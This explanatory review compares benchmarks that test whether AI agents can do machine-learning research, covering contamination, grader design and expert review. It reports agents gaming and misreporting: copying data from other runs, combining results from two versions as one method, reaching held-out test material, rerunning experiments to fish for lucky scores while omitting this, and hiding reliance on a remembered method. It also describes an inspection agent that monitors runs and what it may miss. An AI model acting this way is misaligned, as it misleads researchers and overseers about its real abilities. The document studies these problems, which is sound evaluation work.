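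If a 2027 model scores higher than GPT-5 on these tasks, it may be better at research, or its training data may contain more about them. Prior knowledge of the method makes the comparison unfair, even though it does not guarantee success. In a test by Epoch AI, models with this knowledge did better but did not fully solve the task. GPT-5's own scores do not become less valid over time, because its training data stays the same.

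Builders could replace the tasks every year with ones from new papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues hope other researchers will add recent tasks to ResearchGym and turn it into a "live benchmark". But each new task would need the same slow manual work.

A new edition would also make progress harder to measure, since average scores could change because the papers are easier or harder. The builders could check for this by running some older models on both editions. Older models are especially useful because they can't have read papers that appeared after their training.

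Selecting award-winning papers slows renewal. ResearchGym's five source papers had been public for 8 to 16 months when it came out, so a yearly edition built the same way could already be partly contaminated for the newest models at release.

### Other defences against prior knowledge

FrontierCS 2 cuts the agent off from the internet so that it can't download the authors' code. The agent works in a sealed environment connected only to a program that passes on its patches and its calls to the model.

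This does not stop a model from using what it learned in training, and some of the source papers are old or well known. The DNA-matching task apparently comes from Edlib, a software library described in a 2017 paper. Another task uses *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), which replaces a standard part of a neural network with a formula so short that a model could easily remember the whole method.

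Mang and colleagues also have more than 100 unpublished tasks. Keeping these private stops AI companies from training on them, even by accident, but a model can still learn about the source papers, which are presumably public.

RSI-Forge uses only papers from 2026 and likewise limits the agent's network access to its model. The tasks also use new data, so remembering a paper's best settings is less useful. These measures protect well against models whose training ended before 2026. For newer models, the protection depends on whether the papers appeared after the training cutoff, and Wang and colleagues do not compare these dates. Their tasks will age like ResearchGym's, but an automated system can replace them much faster.

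Many papers, including recent ones, apply an established technique to a new problem, so a model may know the technique without having seen the source paper. This knowledge is ordinary expertise and not a leak, but the score would be the same in both cases.

*MLS-Bench* shows the agent the best reproducible methods, so remembering them gives no advantage, and the team turned off web search in the main experiments. However, a model may know a better method that the team could not reproduce, or one that appeared after they built the task. The benchmark therefore becomes more outdated whenever somebody publishes a better method. Adding that method to an existing task should be easier than building a new task, but the team would still have to reproduce the method's published performance.

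A benchmark that shows agents the best methods can test whether they improve on current knowledge, but not whether they could have reached a published idea unaided, which ResearchGym tries to measure.

### Remembering the method and still having to beat it

How much an agent gains from remembering the published method also depends on the score it needs to succeed. In ResearchGym, the agent only has to beat the baselines, so a perfect copy of SD-LoRA from memory would count as an improvement. In the FrontierCS 2 video task, an exact copy of the authors' code would miss the 4% speed margin.

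Still, an agent that remembers the method has a large head start. Suppose the video generator takes 1,000 seconds per clip without the withheld method and 700 seconds with it, so the agent has to reach 672 seconds to pass. An agent that knows nothing about the method has to save 328 seconds. One that remembers it can restore the original code, save only 28 more seconds, perhaps through ordinary tuning, and get the same pass.

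The requirement gives no protection if somebody has already published a better method. The oldest source paper in FrontierCS 2 dates from 2008 and is apparently about generating software tests automatically. Researchers have had 18 years to improve on it, so an agent might beat the reference score by remembering one of their methods. To show that an agent had found something new, the builders would have to compare its result with that of the best method known today.

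An agent could also pass with a remembered method because of a weak reimplementation, which is a risk in RSI-Forge, or by luck if the builders required no minimum margin.

Requiring the agent to beat the reference protects best when the paper is recent and its code is well tuned, and only if the required margin is larger than the random variation. Even then, beating the reference shows that the agent added something to the published method, not that it could have invented the method.

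### Scores gained without the intended work

An agent can get a good score by reward hacking even if it neither remembers nor invents a useful method. In early trials of ResearchGym, a Claude Code agent working on the time-series task could not generate an artificial dataset it needed. It searched the machine, found folders from five earlier runs and copied the data from one of them.

Garikaparthi and colleagues call this unambiguous cheating. The agent seems to have copied mainly an input that the task told agents to generate with a supplied script, so it may have skipped a preparation step without gaining a finished result. But if it could read those folders, it could also have copied another agent's method. The team isolated the runs before the final experiments.

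A more misleading case was the Claude Code retrieval result that the team later threw out. The agent had tested two versions of its program on the Flickr pictures:

| Version | Right caption found for a picture | Right picture found for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.0% | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.1% | 79.26% |
| Result the agent reported | 79.0% | 79.26% |

Neither version could do both jobs, but the agent reported the better result from each as if they came from a single method. The withheld method finds the right picture for at most 70.3% of the captions, so the agent's combined result would have looked like a large improvement. Both results came from real measurements, so a check that only looked for invented figures would have missed the problem. The agent had also swapped the labels of two other tests.

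In RSI-Forge, the main concern was access to the test. The grader loads the test data into memory and deletes the files before it runs the agent's program. A separate model also reads the submitted code and gives it a score of zero if it breaks the rules of the task. But in some tasks, agents could still access other grading material. One expert reviewer found a task whose files described the types of case in the held-out test. An agent could have written a program that recognised each type instead of estimating the required quantity.

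Wang and colleagues had a model search the records of all 480 runs. It found 22 runs (4.6%) in which an agent had gained access to held-out material or another run's graded record. The team kept these runs in the main results. Leaving them out changes each model's median score by at most 0.006 and does not change the ranking.

The effect on the number of successes could be slightly larger. In four of the 68 tasks where a model beat the reimplemented method, at least one successful session was in a flagged run. If all four successes depended on the leak, agents would still have beaten the method in 64 of 120 tasks, or 53% instead of 57%.

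The number of affected runs may be higher, because the search could find only what the records showed. Nobody checked the model's labels. Wang and colleagues provide the tasks only on request, because anyone with the held-out test and its answers could score highly without solving the task. This protects the tasks but makes the work harder for other researchers to repeat.

FrontierCS 2 separates the grader from the agent more strictly, because the grader runs in its own environment and the agent can change only the files that contained the deleted method. In ResearchGym, the grader is in the agent's working folder, where the agent can read and even edit it, so the team has to look for cheating after the run.

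### The inspection agent

Some ResearchGym logs exceed 40 million tokens, too many for a person to read, so Garikaparthi and colleagues had GPT-5 inspect the finished runs. GPT-5 first works out what an honest result would look like. It then checks whether the training happened, traces each reported score to the files it came from, and compares the grader with the original. It also reads the agent's messages for signs of whether a problem was accidental.

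The inspection agent marks each run as a pass, as suspicious or as needing human review. Changing the grader or inventing a result makes a run suspicious automatically, while an incomplete evaluation normally leads to a review. These are the 46 verdicts that the team reports:

| Runs | Pass | Suspicious | Needs review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own agent | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 0 | 6 |
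| Codex | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Altered records made to test the inspection agent | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 16 |

Six of the verdicts are on records that the team altered to test whether the inspection agent could tell cheating from harmless changes. The other 40 are on real runs, of which 13 passed, 11 were suspicious and 16 needed review. The team's own agent had 25 inspected runs but only 23 verdicts, and the paper does not explain the difference.

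People then reviewed the verdicts and concluded that every suspicious run involved cheating. If so, the team's own agent cheated in at least 11 of 25 runs, although it was instructed not to use dummy data or hard-code any component. Some of these runs were incomplete, and the paper does not report how many of the 11 were among the 15 in the main experiment. Cheating would normally raise scores, so it can't explain why GPT-5 did so badly overall. However, it would be useful to know the verdict on the single successful run.

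A suspicious verdict therefore seems reliable, but it is unclear how much cheating the inspection agent missed, because the paper uses "false negative" inconsistently. The text reports a high "false negative" rate, meaning that the agent sent many harmless runs for review. The note under the table uses the term in its usual sense and warns that some cheating may have gone unflagged.

The Claude Code verdicts give reason to take that warning seriously. Both cheating cases the paper describes in detail were Claude Code runs, and the inspection agent's instructions list both kinds of behaviour as likely grounds for suspicion. Yet the agent marked none of the seven Claude Code runs as suspicious. It may have sent the two runs for review, or they may not have been among the seven.

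The team tuned the inspection agent's instructions on kinds of cheating they had thought of, so the agent may be worse at noticing other kinds. It also uses GPT-5, the same model as the team's research agent, so it may overlook the same mistakes.

An inspection cost only $0.59 on average and took about seven minutes, so it is worth doing even if it misses some cases. To estimate how many it misses, people would have to read some of the runs that passed.

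## Tests that use unpublished research

A model can't have learned a method from a paper that appeared after its training ended, and an agent can't look up an unreleased paper. Two tests from 2026 rely on this. Epoch AI withheld a recent training method that the two main models it tested had not been trained on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its answers.

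### Inventing a way to train a model

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a withheld-method task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a post-training technique that scored higher than a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Post-training is the stage in which developers train a model on particular skills after it has learned from a huge amount of text. Each agent had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, 250 times what a ResearchGym run could use.

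The withheld method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a reward, such as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. SDPO addresses a weakness of this approach, which is that a reward of 0 doesn't show which of several hundred tokens was the mistake.

SDPO also uses feedback on the attempt, such as an error message. As *Test-Time Self-Distillation* explains, the model becomes its own teacher once it has this feedback. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions,

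p(next token | problem, attempt so far)

towards the ones it makes with the feedback in view:

p(next token | problem, feedback, attempt so far)

Suppose a program crashed because it read the first item of an empty list. A model given the error message should assign the faulty line a lower probability, and the model is then trained to do the same without the message. One failed attempt therefore yields hundreds of small corrections instead of a single number.

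Neither agent found this idea or anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the parts of the method within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods Sol had access to. Owen (2026), in a longer report with the same title, puts Fable 5 at 2%, practically no improvement.

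The agents' own write-ups were more flattering. When they stopped making progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs, giving them more chances at a lucky score. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, so a useless method can seem to beat the baseline. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

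A grader that recorded only the best score would have accepted the lucky runs. A stricter grader could have rejected them, for instance by averaging over fixed random seeds, as Prime Intellect did. But a script would not have detected the borrowed ideas or the misleading descriptions, which Owen and Bye found by reading the agents' work.

One paper is a very small sample, and SDPO may be unusually hard to discover. Fable 5's result may also understate the underlying model's abilities, because Anthropic deliberately limited them on frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Yet the same model did well in Prime Intellect's speedrun, where known techniques were enough. Most of SDPO's gain, by contrast, presumably came from one new idea.

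### Models that already knew the method

Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorised the paper's details, so Epoch AI could see how much that knowledge helped.

Astra got the highest score, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when describing the method, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with poor results. It then presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Neither model matched the original paper.

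Judged by scores alone, Astra would look like the most inventive of the four agents, but it was mostly remembering. Its search for "SDPO" revealed this. An agent that remembered the idea but not the name would have left much less evidence.

It is hard to say how much memory added to Astra's score, because Astra is also newer than Sol and probably better at research in general. In a cleaner comparison that kept the model the same, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still fell short of the published result. Since the model had been given the idea, some of the shortfall must come from execution. Garikaparthi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they gave GPT-5 short hints, but Owen and Bye's agent was much stronger and had the whole paper. Ideas were also a problem, since no model came up with anything like SDPO without having seen it.

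Fable 5.1's attempt also shows that execution involves more than writing code that runs. It stopped after a few bad results, although it presumably had information that the method had worked in the paper. A researcher who trusted the paper would have suspected a bug or a poor setting first.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Unlike Epoch AI's test, the "shadow evaluation" by Kirgis and colleagues gives the agent no score to improve. The agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper in response. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

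The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for GPUs. It could use the open web because the answers were not there.

One paper's research question is whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent trained a model towards traits such as formality or cheerfulness and treated each resulting change in the weights as a direction. It then compared these directions and tried combining them.

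The other paper is about TabPFN and similar models, which predict values for rows of a table using labelled examples supplied as input. If a hospital used such a model and its patients gradually changed, the predictions could get worse without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new rows and use a property specific to this kind of model.

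The authors gave the agent's papers these ratings:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Table paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Before the runs, 12 of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. The agents' engineering was more surprising. Of the 11 coauthors who answered whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, nine expected it to, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU machines without help. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable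 draft. By contrast, an older agent in ResearchGym kept waiting for a job that had crashed hours before.

### Giving up too soon

Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early ideas. The agents then quickly discarded these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They started with the most ambitious idea each time, so they were left with the weakest.

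In the personality run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the table run, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, though it had more than 100 hours left. It concluded that no alarm of the required kind could work and wrote a paper saying so. It may have done this partly because the task required a paper and gave it no way to report failure.

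The agents could send drafts to a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. The reviews listed serious and trivial problems side by side, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

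Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. They also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The team repeated the table task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw or Opus had caused the poor result. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. It did find and use a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Like the first agent, though, it ended with a negative result and no new method.

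Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that result honestly, whereas the same model had hidden its reruns in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the Opus runs either, though seven of 11 coauthors had expected selective reporting. When subagents (helper copies of the model) misreported results, the main agent caught the errors before the final draft. One plausible explanation for the difference is that Epoch AI's agents had a metric to improve, but there are too few runs to be sure, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

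### What a score would have missed

The table paper is the clearest example of how an expert's rating can differ from a metric's result. After giving up on the special features of TabPFN, the agent proposed a simpler alarm that uses only a model's predictions. On artificial data, the alarm beat two published methods, Detectron and D3M. A benchmark with those methods as baselines would have counted this as a success, but Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, gave it the lowest possible rating.

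Nguyen recognised the alarm as either an existing method or part of another one. The agent had also compared the alarm with its own reimplementation of D3M instead of the public original code, so the baseline may have been too weak. On real data, the alarm's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

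A well-built grader could have caught some of these problems by running the authors' D3M code, as FrontierCS 2 does with the code it deletes, and by holding back real data for the final test. A script that detects an old method under a new description would be much harder to write.

A script would also have trouble with the paper's main argument. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen had worked with these signals and agreed that they don't work, so the agent's measurements were probably right, but they didn't support such a general conclusion.

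In the personality paper, the measure was flawed. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then judged the result mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. A model trained to be cheerful, for example, could score well by using cheerful words without being more cheerful in any other way. Benchmark builders normally supply the measure, so withheld-method tasks do not test whether an agent would avoid this mistake.

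An expert can also give credit for findings that the metric doesn't cover. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that copying only the style of such answers did not have this effect. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, considered this result significant because it was unexpected. A score for how well the agent controlled personality traits would not have reflected it.

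### Graders who know their own answer

An author who has spent months on a question is well placed to spot a bad answer, but may undervalue a good one that takes a different approach. Africa remarked, in a comment outside the formal review, that the agent's paper missed the point of the authors' own paper. Both reviewers also knew that they were reading an AI's work. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

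These biases probably did not decide the outcome here, because the objections were specific and the agent's own reviewer had made many of them. They would matter more for a borderline paper. Independent experts could control for them by grading the human and AI papers without knowing which was which. Without that control, there is no human score to compare with the agent's 1 and 2. Conference reviewing is also very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

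The small number of papers is a more serious limitation. The agent had no acceptances in two attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0% to 84%, even if the two papers are a random sample of good research. The reviews and logs make a high rate seem unlikely, but they can't provide a precise estimate. Adding papers is hard because each one needs authors who are willing to share unpublished work and spend days on the review.

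These papers also don't stay unpublished for long. The personality paper came out in July 2026, so later models may have been trained on it, and testing them cleanly requires another unpublished paper. The table paper was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they could not release the agent's paper or its detailed logs for others to check. Grades from different papers are hard to compare, because both the questions and the reviewers differ.

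Scored tasks avoid much of this. A laboratory can run the same script on every new model, and other researchers can repeat the measurement without finding the original judges. A full run of FrontierCS 2 with Opus 5.5 costs about $1,400 for 48 tasks, less than half the model budget for a single shadow evaluation. Scores can also show partial progress. If the next model reached 40% of SDPO's gain, Epoch AI would see a clear improvement over 15%, whereas an author might reject both papers. Builders can keep scored tasks secret too, as Jaffe and Sherburn do with TasteVal.

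Repeatability is especially valuable while the models change so quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of the models from late 2026, so the two rejections are evidence about mid-2026 agents. The nearest newer evidence is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, though the tasks were not specifically machine-learning research.
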